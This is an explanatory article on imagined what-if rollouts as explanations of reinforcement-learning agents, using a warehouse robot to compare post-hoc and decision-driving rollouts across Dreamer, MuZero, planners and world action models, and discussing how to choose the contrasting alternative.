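# Imagined what-if trajectories as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

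## What a what-if rollout is and what it is meant to explain

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring in more reward. What it learns is usually stored in a neural network that nobody can read directly, so people who build or work with such agents have looked for ways to explain individual decisions. One way is to compare what would follow from the action the agent took with what would follow from an action it passed over.

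Suppose a robot carries crates from a warehouse's loading dock to its packing station. It can take a short aisle of 15 steps or a long one of 17. During the day, people push carts through the short aisle to pick orders, and a lamp over its entrance stays lit while they work. One morning the robot turns into the long aisle, and a supervisor asks why it did not take the short one. A screen plays two predicted futures side by side. In one, the robot takes the long aisle and delivers its crate at step 17. In the other, it enters the short aisle, meets a cart, waits, backs out and delivers at step 40. This satisfies the supervisor, but it may not explain why the robot turned into the long aisle. We need some terms to settle whether it does.

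### The robot's problem in symbols

At each step the robot is in some state $s$: where it stands, what it carries, where the carts are. It takes an action $a$, such as turning left or waiting, and receives a reward $r$, here 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy, written $\pi$. The standard picture, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, also needs a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. (A real robot cannot see round corners, so it works from a partial observation of the state.)

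Rewards arrive at different times, and the agent needs a single number to compare one course with another. That number is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, each shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts. An example in Murphy's (2025) overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, also fits the warehouse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ after 15 steps and $0.99^{17} = 0.84$ after 17. The two extra steps of the long aisle therefore lower the reward's value by about 0.02.

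The future is uncertain, so agents work with expected returns. Two functions express them:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s] \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a]$$

$V$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot always follows the policy. $Q$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$, which need not be the policy's action, and then follows the policy. An agent that has learned good Q-values can act by taking the action with the highest Q-value, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$.

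Suppose that while the lamp is lit, a cart blocks the short aisle on three trips in ten, and that a blocked trip takes 40 steps, which makes its reward worth 0.67. Then the short aisle has a Q-value of $0.7 \times 0.86 + 0.3 \times 0.67 = 0.80$, against 0.84 for the long one. The long aisle is therefore the better choice, as it would be at any blocking rate above about 9%. With the lamp off and the carts gone, the short aisle is better, at 0.86 against 0.84.

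A supervisor who reads "0.84 against 0.80" learns how the robot ranks the aisles but nothing about carts. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe the Q-value as a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is but discards the events that make it good. The two films on the screen show those events.

### From a number to two futures

Showing what a robot would do without moving it requires either a simulator or a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Running a policy forward in one of these produces a rollout, a sequence of states and actions, and the number of steps is its horizon. The action or plan the agent chose is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. A what-if rollout starts with the foil, and the viewer sees it beside the rollout of the fact.

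*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version. Its agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding traps and a monster, and a user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns the user's route into a second policy, runs both policies forward, and reports the consequences that differ. If the environment's transition function isn't available, the method uses a separately trained model instead. The foil, meaning the alternative the user asks about, is a whole route in this example. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain reinforcement-learning agents, the foil can also be a more cautious way of acting or a different control strategy.

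*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses the simplest method, with an agent that drives on a simulated highway. At a given state, the program forces the agent to take a different action from the one it would choose, then lets the policy drive for a fixed number of further steps. It then resets the simulator to the same state and lets the agent act as it normally would. The viewer sees the counterfactual car as a red rectangle moving away from the real one.

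This recipe closely matches the definition of $Q$, in which the agent takes the given action once and then follows the policy. A what-if rollout is in effect one draw from the many futures over which $Q$ averages, cut off at the horizon. A single draw is concrete, but it can easily mislead. In the warehouse, seven out of ten draws for the short aisle would show a clear run that beats the long route by two steps, but the screen showed one of the other three. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the option of following the most probable transition at every step, which here would show the clear run and make the robot's choice of the long aisle look like a mistake. Both rollouts show something that could happen, but the reason to take the long aisle is its better average over all the possible outcomes, which a single rollout can't show.

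The supervisor's question about this morning is also ambiguous. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates asking which futures are plausible under different actions from asking what would have happened in the same episode, with every hidden circumstance unchanged. Perhaps no cart stood in the short aisle this morning, and a world model can be right about carts in general without being able to determine that. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer the same-episode question on its own, however much data it has. The paper's remedy is to start from the observed outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. On four simulators, the predictions then captured 86–96% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, up from 38–46%. However, the remedy assumes that action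 and disturbance act as separate forces, and it can fail at discontinuities such as a collision with a parked cart.

### Why this rather than that

The supervisor wanted to know why the robot took the long aisle rather than the short one, not everything that led to the turn. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the same cause can answer one such question but not another. His *Making a Difference* discusses an example in which a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves explains why India rather than some other country had one. Similarly, the fact that the robot had a crate to deliver explains why it drove down the long aisle rather than standing still, but not why it didn't take the short aisle, since the delivery was a reason to take either.

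Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this work into artificial intelligence. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, and Miller (2018) points out in *Contrastive Explanation* that the foil then reveals what they expected, and so what they do not know. The supervisor expected the short aisle because it is shorter. A good answer can therefore skip what the two routes share and go straight to the carts. Contrastive questions also help people fix things. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the engine run, so a full list of them would be little help in fixing the car. The owner needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally.

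To explain why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), Lipton says "we must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q", a rule Miller adopts. The rule requires causes, but a what-if rollout shows effects. Lipton distinguishes forward counterfactuals, in which we change something earlier and work out what follows, from backward ones, in which we suppose a different outcome and work out what would have been different before it. "Why the long aisle rather than the short one?" calls for backward reasoning about what led to the robot's choice, while "What if it had taken the short one?" calls for forward reasoning. Miller's survey of the social science of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), also classes what-if questions separately from why-questions. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not explicitly answer the original 'why' question",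 though a viewer may infer the agent's preferences from what it gave up.

A prediction of a delay at step 20 can cause the robot to turn at step 1, even though the delay itself cannot. If the robot compared the two futures before it turned, the predicted cart was among the causes of the turn, and showing it fully answers the supervisor's question. Otherwise, showing the cart answers a different question from the one the supervisor asked.

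### Other ways to explain the same turn

What-if rollouts are a small part of the research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents. Of the more than 250 papers that Saulières reviews, six compare an agent's trajectory with an alternative one, while 32 concern saliency maps and 29 concern policy summaries. Saulières lists a few closely related methods, including the highway method, under another heading.

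A saliency map is a heat map over the robot's camera image that marks the pixels that most influenced its decision. Reward decomposition splits the Q-value into one part for each kind of reward. If a robot has separate rewards for speed and safety, the decomposition shows how much of each it expects from either aisle. A policy summary is a selection of clips that show how the robot generally behaves. A changed-state explanation shows how the situation would have to differ for the robot to choose the foil, for example that it would have taken the short aisle if the lamp had been off.

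Authors use the word "counterfactual" for two of these. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) uses it for a changed-state explanation, which presents a similar state in which the agent would act differently. Amitai and colleagues use it for a different action from the same state. The difference matters because a changed-state explanation shows what the agent's choice depends on, while a what-if rollout shows what the choice leads to.

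### Three tests

One can ask three separate things of the films on the supervisor's screen.

1. Are they true of the environment? If the robot took each aisle, would events go as predicted?
2. Are they useful to people? Does someone who has seen them predict the robot better, or correct it better?
3. Are they faithful to the choice? Do they report what actually produced it?

A rollout can succeed on one of these without succeeding on the others. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), even the most informative rollouts of an agent's behaviour left people barely better than chance at recognising what it would do, so true rollouts can be close to useless. A rollout can also be faithful to the agent's reasoning but false about the world. A robot that plans with a poor world model may take a detour to avoid a cart that is not there, and a rollout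 showing the imaginary cart correctly explains the detour. Yau and colleagues describe a similar case in blackjack, where an agent that had learned from too little experience stopped drawing cards early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. An explanation of the early stop has to include that overestimate, which a simulation of the real game would not show.

The two films of the warehouse robot can be true and useful without being faithful to how it chooses. Suppose the robot has no world model and predicts nothing. Through trial and error, it has learned a network that maps camera images to turns. At the dock, the network responds to the lamp, sending the robot down the long aisle when the lamp is lit and the short aisle when it is dark. An engineer builds an accurate simulator of the warehouse and uses it to make the two films. The films are true because carts block the short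 aisle about as often as the simulator predicts. They are also useful because the supervisor concludes from them that the robot avoids carts, predicts that it will take the long aisle by day and the short one by night, and is right every time. The supervisor can even use this conclusion to correct the robot's behavior. Moving order-picking to the afternoon clears the short aisle in the morning, the lamp goes dark, and the robot takes the short aisle. But the predicted cart played no part in any of the robot's choices. The films are post-hoc rollouts, which are made only to explain.

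A second robot in the same warehouse runs both aisles through a world model before each turn and takes the better one. Its films might match the first robot's frame for frame, so the supervisor couldn't tell from the screen which robot is on the floor. But the second robot's films are decision-driving rollouts, because deleting the cart from the predicted future would make the robot turn into the short aisle.

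Delays behind carts presumably taught the first robot to heed the lamp, so carts belong in an account of its training. But a forecast of today's cart is not part of its decision today, as someone who takes the films as the robot's reasons would think. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a definition that can separate the two cases. It says that an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose, then, that a quick trip down the short aisle is guaranteed while the lamp stays lit. The planning robot no longer has a reason to go round, but the lamp-follower still does so.

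In the lamp-follower's case, the films provide what Miller's survey calls a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the agent reached it. A justification may be enough for years if the supervisor only schedules carts. But if the bulb burns out, the films will still correctly predict a jam in the short aisle, and the supervisor will expect the robot to go round when it will actually drive into the carts.

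## Where prediction enters the agent's decision

Films alone can't distinguish the lamp-following robot from the planning one. To tell them apart, one has to examine the program that computes the turn from the camera image and see whether any part of it predicts what will happen next.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, sort agents that have a world model by when they use it. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to select its actions. In background planning, it uses the model to improve its policy, for example by practising on simulated experience, and it may make no predictions once training ends. Only an agent that predicts at decision time can produce decision-driving rollouts. Reading the program can show that a rollout comes before the action, but that is only half of the definition. Testing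 the other half, that changing the rollout would change the action, takes an experiment, because a program can compute a prediction that doesn't affect its actions.

### A predictor added from outside

The lamp-follower is model-free, meaning it learned to act directly from experience, without a world model. The engineer makes its films in a separate simulator. After the forced first turn, the simulator draws what the camera would see, and a copy of the robot's network picks the next turn from that image. This repeats until the horizon.

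After the first turn, every action in the resulting film comes from the robot's real policy, so the film is good evidence of how the robot would respond if events went that way. The events come from the engineer's simulator. If the engineer deletes the carts from the simulator, the film changes, but the robot still turns into the long aisle.

This is still true if a learned world model replaces the simulator. The transition model that van der Waa and colleagues train for their explanations can also be separate from the agent. A discovery about the agent's own network could change the conclusion, because "model-free" describes how an agent learned, and its network may still form plans internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this possibility.

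### Dreamer, which practises on predictions

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present its third version, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a hand-built sequence of lessons. Its world model has six parts:

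$$\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(sequence model)}\\
z_t &\sim q(\,\cdot \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{(encoder)}\\
\hat z_t &\sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t) && \text{(dynamics predictor)}\\
\hat r_t &\sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(reward predictor)}\\
\hat c_t &\sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(continue predictor)}\\
\hat x_t &\sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(decoder)}
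\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$. The sequence model keeps a memory, $h_t$, of what the robot has seen and done. The encoder combines this memory with the current image to produce a short code, $z_t$. The dynamics predictor predicts the same code from the memory alone, so it can be used for future steps that the camera has not yet recorded. The remaining parts use the memory and code to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image.

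Training fits all six parts to recorded experience by minimising a weighted sum of three losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$. The prediction loss penalises errors in the pictures, rewards and continuation signals. The dynamics loss moves the guess $\hat z_t$ towards the code the encoder produces once the image arrives. The representation loss moves the code towards the guess, so codes become easier to predict.

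Two further networks learn behaviour. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from each state. A practice run starts at a recorded moment, say at the dock with the lamp lit. The actor picks a turn, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies a code for an image that no camera took, and the actor picks again, up to a horizon of $T = 16$. The critic's estimate $v_t$ covers whatever lies beyond. Working backwards from the last step, where $R_T^\lambda = v_T$, the program computes a return for each earlier one:

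$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right)$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far this return relies on the imagined steps rather than on the critic. In a simplified form that Murphy gives, the actor then minimises

$$-\sum_t \left(R_t^\lambda - v_t\right)\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the memory and code together, and the program treats the bracket as a fixed number. If a turn led to a better return than the critic had estimated, the bracket is positive and training makes that turn more likely.

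Once the robot is at work, Dreamer stops imagining trajectories and picks each action "by sampling from the actor network without lookahead planning" (Hafner et al.). The encoder and the sequence model still run, because the actor takes the memory and the code as input rather than the raw image. Part of the world model therefore contributes to each action, but only by describing the present.

If an engineer edits a Dreamer robot's dynamics predictor so that carts never appear, the robot at the dock will still turn into the long aisle, because the edit doesn't change any step between the image and the turn. If the actor then practises in the edited model for long enough, the robot will start taking the short aisle. The predicted carts helped to form the policy, but the robot doesn't use them when it chooses an aisle. A Dreamer robot may even have ended up following the lamp.

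A film from Dreamer's world model is more closely tied to the agent than one from an outside simulator, because the policy was trained in that model. It is still a post-hoc rollout rather than a recording of training. The training rollouts started from other moments and used earlier versions of the actor and the world model. They also lasted only 16 steps, so none contained the whole of either film, where the deliveries come 17 and 40 steps after the dock. The actor could learn about anything beyond those 16 steps only from the critic's value estimate.

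The pictures, too, are only for the viewer. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the second version of Dreamer, which predicts no images while training the actor, so one graphics processor can run 2,500 imagined sequences in parallel. Decoding these sequences into pictures later is still sound, because the picture term in Dreamer's loss forces all the information in the observations through the hidden state, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They observe that Dreamer learns its world model mainly to make training efficient, but that the same model can show what would have followed from an action the user expected.

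### Planners that compare futures before acting

The planning robot does predict before every turn. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the usual method, model-predictive control. The robot searches for the sequence of actions that scores best in its world model, carries out only the first action, then takes a new camera image and searches again. The cross-entropy method is one common way to search.

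1. Draw a batch of random action sequences.
2. Run each one through the world model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best few and shift the sampling towards sequences like them.
4. Repeat several times, then carry out the first action of the result.

In the warehouse, the robot would have to run each sequence more than once, because a search that kept the best single runs would keep those where the short aisle happened to be clear. With enough runs per sequence, the average result reflects the risk of meeting carts, and the search samples the long aisle more often. The robot's choice of turn then depends on the carts it predicts from the image.

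A film of this process can be a decision-driving rollout, though it shows only one of the many runs behind the score, and the robot may drop the plan's later steps as soon as the next image arrives. If the supervisor's foil is the short aisle, the planner probably tried it, and the engineer can show a rollout from the record. If the foil is waiting at the dock until the carts had gone, the search may never have drawn that sequence. The engineer can run it through the same world model afterwards, but then a decision-driving rollout of the fact plays beside a post-hoc rollout of the foil, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them. The search draws candidates at random, so rerunning it may not show which ones it originally tried, and the engineer needs a log of the original search.

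Having a world model doesn't mean that an agent plans in this way. Murphy notes that Dreamer grew out of an earlier agent, PlaNet, which used model-predictive control. PlaNet searched in its model before each action, whereas Dreamer's actor is only trained in its model.

### MuZero and the hidden state that need not be a picture

MuZero, from the company DeepMind, also plans before each move, but nobody can watch its predictions directly. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, showed that it could match the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without having the rules. Its model consists of three functions:

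$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy $p$, which gives a probability for each next action, and a value $v$, which is the expected return.

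From $s^0$, the agent builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well, that the policy $p$ gives high probability, or that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches an untried action, $g$ computes a new hidden state and $f$ estimates its value. The search then uses this value to update the averages on the path back to the root. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the agent picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

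Training runs the model for $K = 5$ steps along recorded play and minimises

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $u$ is the actual reward, $z$ is the final result or an estimate of the return from later play, and $\pi$ is the policy that the tree search produced. The last term keeps the network's weights small. Unlike Dreamer's loss, this one has no term for the picture, so training doesn't push the hidden state to encode a cart's position unless that position helps to predict reward, value or policy.

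Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and revises it by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ supplies the action $A$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. A model has an operator of its own, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

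$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

A model can satisfy this and still leave out much of what could happen. When the robot turns into the short aisle by day, the next state is a clear aisle worth 0.87 with probability 0.7, or a blocked one worth 0.68 with probability 0.3. The operator gives $0.99 \times (0.7 \times 0.87 + 0.3 \times 0.68) = 0.80$. A model in which the turn always leads to a single state worth 0.813 gives the same result, $0.99 \times 0.813 = 0.80$. This model ranks the aisles correctly but doesn't distinguish an aisle blocked by a cart from a clear one. MuZero's training pushes towards such mergers because its deterministic dynamics function returns a single hidden state for each action, and that state has to represent both cases.

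As one adds policies and functions to the condition, fewer models satisfy it, and in the limit only a perfect model remains. Planning doesn't require a perfect model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model assign each policy its correct value, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$. Several models can meet this condition even for all policies at once, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the environment. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid of four rooms, and a model that meets the condition contains many diagonal moves that the environment forbids, but the errors cancel out in the values. A video of trajectories from that model would show the agent making impossible moves, even though the policy behind them would be optimal.

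The 2021 paper also connects this condition to MuZero. Under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in $\tilde v_\pi$, but only for the policy the agent currently follows. This limitation matters for what-if rollouts because a foil departs from that policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the model can become less accurate for policies unlike the one that collected its data.

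An engineer can still attach a decoder. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* does this for the hidden states in the search tree, and the decoder reconstructs valid positions in the board game Gomoku clearly. But a decoder can recover only what the hidden state retains, and *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision* (2021) warns that reconstruction may be infeasible. Given the merged aisle state, a decoder might draw a cart, an empty floor or a blur, and none of these would show what the search used. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) also found that imagined hidden states usually drift away from those the agent computes from real observations, so a decoder that works on the latter may decode imagined states incorrectly. It may be better to train the model to reconstruct observations from the start. When Hamrick and colleagues did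 this with MuZero, its model became slightly more accurate and its behaviour stayed much the same.

For an ordinary MuZero, a faithful display is less vivid, showing how often the search tried each move and what rewards and values it predicted along the way. The search produced these numbers before the agent moved, but they may not have changed the move, since Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the agent played Atari games well even when the policy network alone chose the moves.

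### World action models

A world action model is a robot policy trained to predict future video together with actions. Many of these models start from a video generator trained on a large amount of footage. The generator turns random noise into video by removing the noise over several steps. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes four designs that differ in whether any video exists when the robot moves.

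In the imagine-then-execute design, the video comes first. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write it as

$$p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(a \mid v, o, l)\; p(v \mid o, l)\, dv$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $l$ the instruction, $v$ the sequence of future frames and $a$ the sequence of actions. In practice, the robot generates a video and a second network works out which actions would bring it about. A warehouse robot with the instruction to deliver a crate might generate a view of the long aisle sliding past, and derive its turn from that.

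This robot generates a video of a future and then finds actions to match it, whereas a planner predicts what follows from a given action. The video generator takes only an observation and an instruction as inputs, so one can't give it a turn into the short aisle and have it predict what follows. To get that foil, one would have to change the instruction, substitute a video of the short aisle, or add a separate world model that accepts actions.

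Joint models remove noise from video and actions together, and each can influence the other as they do so. Because both are finished at the same time, the video can influence the choice of actions only through its noisy intermediate stages, not through the finished frames.

A third design takes internal features from the video network and never finishes the video. To train *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) take the video that followed a demonstrated action and run the generator backwards to find the corresponding noise. The action network then learns from the features of a single pass at that noise. Once deployed, the robot draws fresh noise, makes one pass and acts. Since each noise sample corresponds to one future, an engineer could in principle complete the video afterwards to see the future that the features represented.

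The last design uses video prediction only during training. In Fast-WAM, a mask stops the action branch from reading future frames, and the video branch is removed when the robot runs. The robot acts within 190 milliseconds, more than four times faster than existing models that predict video before acting. Any video displayed for such a robot is post-hoc, as with Dreamer. Yuan and colleagues found that dropping the video barely reduced performance, but Kapoor and colleagues found a severe loss on unfamiliar tasks.

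A world action model can also serve as a planner if it proposes several courses of action and a scorer picks among the predicted futures. The rejected proposals can then serve as foils in an explanation, since they were real candidates in the decision. In a test in *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), with 16 proposals at each of 64 decision points, random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time and a learned scorer 51.6%, a difference within the noise. A perfect choice would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. The predicted futures therefore determined which proposal the robot carried out, but hardly improved on random choice.

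A model can therefore be called a "world action model" whether or not the video it generates affects the robot's action. The table separates the designs, and its last column lists what an outsider would need from the agent's builder to check that the agent fits its description.

| Design | What the agent computes at decision time | What a displayed rollout can honestly be called | Access needed to check it |
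|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent with an added simulator or world model | One pass from observation to action | Post-hoc rollout: what this policy would do and meet in that simulator | A runnable copy of the policy, the simulator, and real events to compare it with |
| Dreamer | Memory and code for the present, then one pass of the actor | Post-hoc rollout from the model in which the policy practised | World model, actor and action-selection code; training records for any claim about practice |
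| Planner that scores action sequences | Rollouts of many candidate sequences | One of the futures the planner compared, if the log contains it; otherwise post-hoc | Log of candidates and scores, and the means to edit a prediction and rerun the choice |
| MuZero | A tree of hidden states with rewards, values and policies | A record of the search, if it shows those numbers; a decoder's interpretation, if it shows pictures | Search tree and network weights; the decoder and its training data |
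| World action model, video first | A future video, then actions to fit it | The future from which the robot derived its actions | The generated video, and the means to swap it before the action network runs |
| World action model, joint | Video and actions together | A future generated alongside the action | The intermediate stages of noise removal, and the means to alter them |
| World action model, features only | Features from an unfinished video | A video completed afterwards from the same noise | The noise sample, the features and the network weights |
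| World action model, video in training only | Actions from the current observation | Post-hoc rollout from a network that learned to predict video | The attention mask and the code that runs on the robot |

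## Choosing the alternative to compare with

The supervisor asked about the short aisle, so the foil was obvious. Often nobody names one, and the engineer has to decide which alternative to show beside the agent's choice. That decision can change what a viewer concludes about the agent. Lipton says that in a sensible contrast, the fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that their differences stand out, and Miller repeats this condition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. It rules out few alternatives here, because all the actions open to an agent at one moment share the same past.

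### Single actions

A driving agent that has come up behind a slow lorry might move into the left lane because it assigns that action the highest Q-value, 10.0. It assigns 9.8 to staying behind the lorry and 2.0 to accelerating, which usually ends in a crash.

The second-best action is staying behind the lorry. Amitai and colleagues use the second-best action as the foil in their highway method because they assume it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. They leave the worst action and actions chosen by the user for later work. A close alternative can reveal a preference. If the film shows the agent giving up a calm drive for a faster one, the viewer learns that this agent values speed. But the two futures may also look so alike that the lane change seems pointless, since the agent itself expects to gain little from it. Chance can also make the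 second-best action look better than the chosen one. If individual returns follow a bell curve around each action's average with a standard deviation of 1, staying behind the lorry beats moving left in about 44% of independently drawn pairs of rollouts.

If the foil is the worst action, the film shows a crash. The viewer learns what the agent avoids, which is useful to someone who doubts that the agent recognises the danger at all. But almost any choice looks good compared with a crash. Staying behind the lorry or taking an action worth 5 would look as good as moving left, so the viewer can't use the film to tell a good driver from a mediocre one.

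Both rules rely on the agent's own ranking of actions. Suppose a gap is opening ahead of the lorry and accelerating is really worth 11, but the agent badly underestimates it at 2.0. The second-best rule will never reveal this mistake, and the worst-action rule will reveal it only because the agent happens to rank accelerating last. Finding such mistakes reliably requires foils chosen without using the agent's Q-values.

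The alternative can come from the user, but users' questions are often too loose to determine which one to show. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Participants most often asked why the plan used an action rather than not using it (75 questions). Only 35 questions asked why it used one action in a given state rather than another named action. "Why did the car move left?" is a question of the first kind, and it doesn't specify whether the alternative is staying put or accelerating. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) uses the term "partial foil" for a question that stands for a whole set of alternative plans. A film can show only one of these plans, so someone still has to choose which.

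The system that chooses the alternative could try to guess which one the user had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. An AI recommended an exercise and compared it in writing with an alternative. Depending on the group, the alternative was the exercise that a model of lay people's answers predicted the participant would choose, a random exercise, or the participant's own earlier answer. On later questions without help, participants scored 47% with the predicted alternative, 41% with the random one and 43% with their own answer, after adjustment for their scores beforehand. The predicted alternative's advantage over the random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and its advantage over the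 participant's own answer was not significant. Participants who had to commit to an answer first also felt less competent and less free. Predicting the user's alternative may therefore be worth the effort, but the evidence is thin and comes from written advice rather than rollouts.

### Whole plans and other agents

Some questions are about a course of action, such as when a passenger asks why the car doesn't stay behind the lorry until the next exit. Forcing one action can't answer that, because the agent's policy takes over at the next step and may undo it. If an engineer forces a warehouse robot into the short aisle, the robot might turn round at once and deliver at step 19. The film would then show a two-step loss, but not what happens when the robot follows the aisle.

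*TalkToAgent* avoids this by holding the foil action for an interval. Its test case is a system of four water tanks, where a user can ask what would happen if one pump stayed at 2.5 volts for a while. A user can also ask for a style of control, such as "more conservative". The program then smooths the agent's actions:

$$a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a'_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the voltage the agent chose and $a'_t$ is the foil's. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the foil closes 30% of the gap at each step. A value above 1 makes the foil more aggressive than the agent. For a request such as "use an on-off controller instead", one language model writes the controller as code and another checks whether the result matches the request. With the best language model, the system sent about 97% of 90 test questions to the right tool. Most errors involved questions about style. For instance, "Keep the same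 action" could be a request for a fixed action, a style or a new policy, and each would give the user a different foil.

Planning research has handled whole-plan foils for longer. *Explainable Planning* (2017) proposes running the plan up to the point where the user disagrees, inserting the user's action, planning again from there and comparing the total costs. Krarup and colleagues turn the user's question into a constraint and solve the whole problem again, and the user can then add more constraints. A foil may turn out to be impossible or only more costly, a distinction *Bridging the Gap* (2020) also makes. In *RADAR-X* (2020), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a fire chief who wants to send both small and big engines. The system explains that the two can't go out together, and can then offer the plan that keeps as much of the chief's proposal as possible.

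These planners follow the user's suggestion as well as they can, but a learned policy may not. If the warehouse robot has hardly ever entered the short aisle with the lamp lit, it may handle a cart there clumsily, and part of the 40-step trip would then reflect its inexperience rather than the aisle. Continuing the foil with the agent's own policy can therefore make the agent's original choice look better than it was. The resulting trajectory still fairly shows what this robot would have done, but it is a poor guide to whether the short aisle was a good idea.

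A second agent can supply both the foil and a competent continuation. The algorithm in *I Don't Think So* (2021) runs one agent, computes what the other would do at every state, and collects the states where they disagree. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) runs each policy for a fixed number of steps from such a state and compares where they end up. This suits someone choosing between an old and a new version of an agent. However, the comparison favors the first agent, because the second must start from situations that the first got into. To address this, *I Don't Think So* repeats the run with the roles swapped. If the second agent is bad, the comparison makes the first look good as reliably as a comparison with the worst action does.

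The second policy can also be the user's own habit. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an agent only where it differs from a policy the user already knows. In the paper's experiment, however, a complete description worked as well or better.

### Turning a question into a foil policy

A user rarely supplies a full policy. Van der Waa and colleagues build one from the user's question. They leave the agent's learned values $Q_t$ alone and add a second set, $Q_I$, that favours the actions in the question:

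$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

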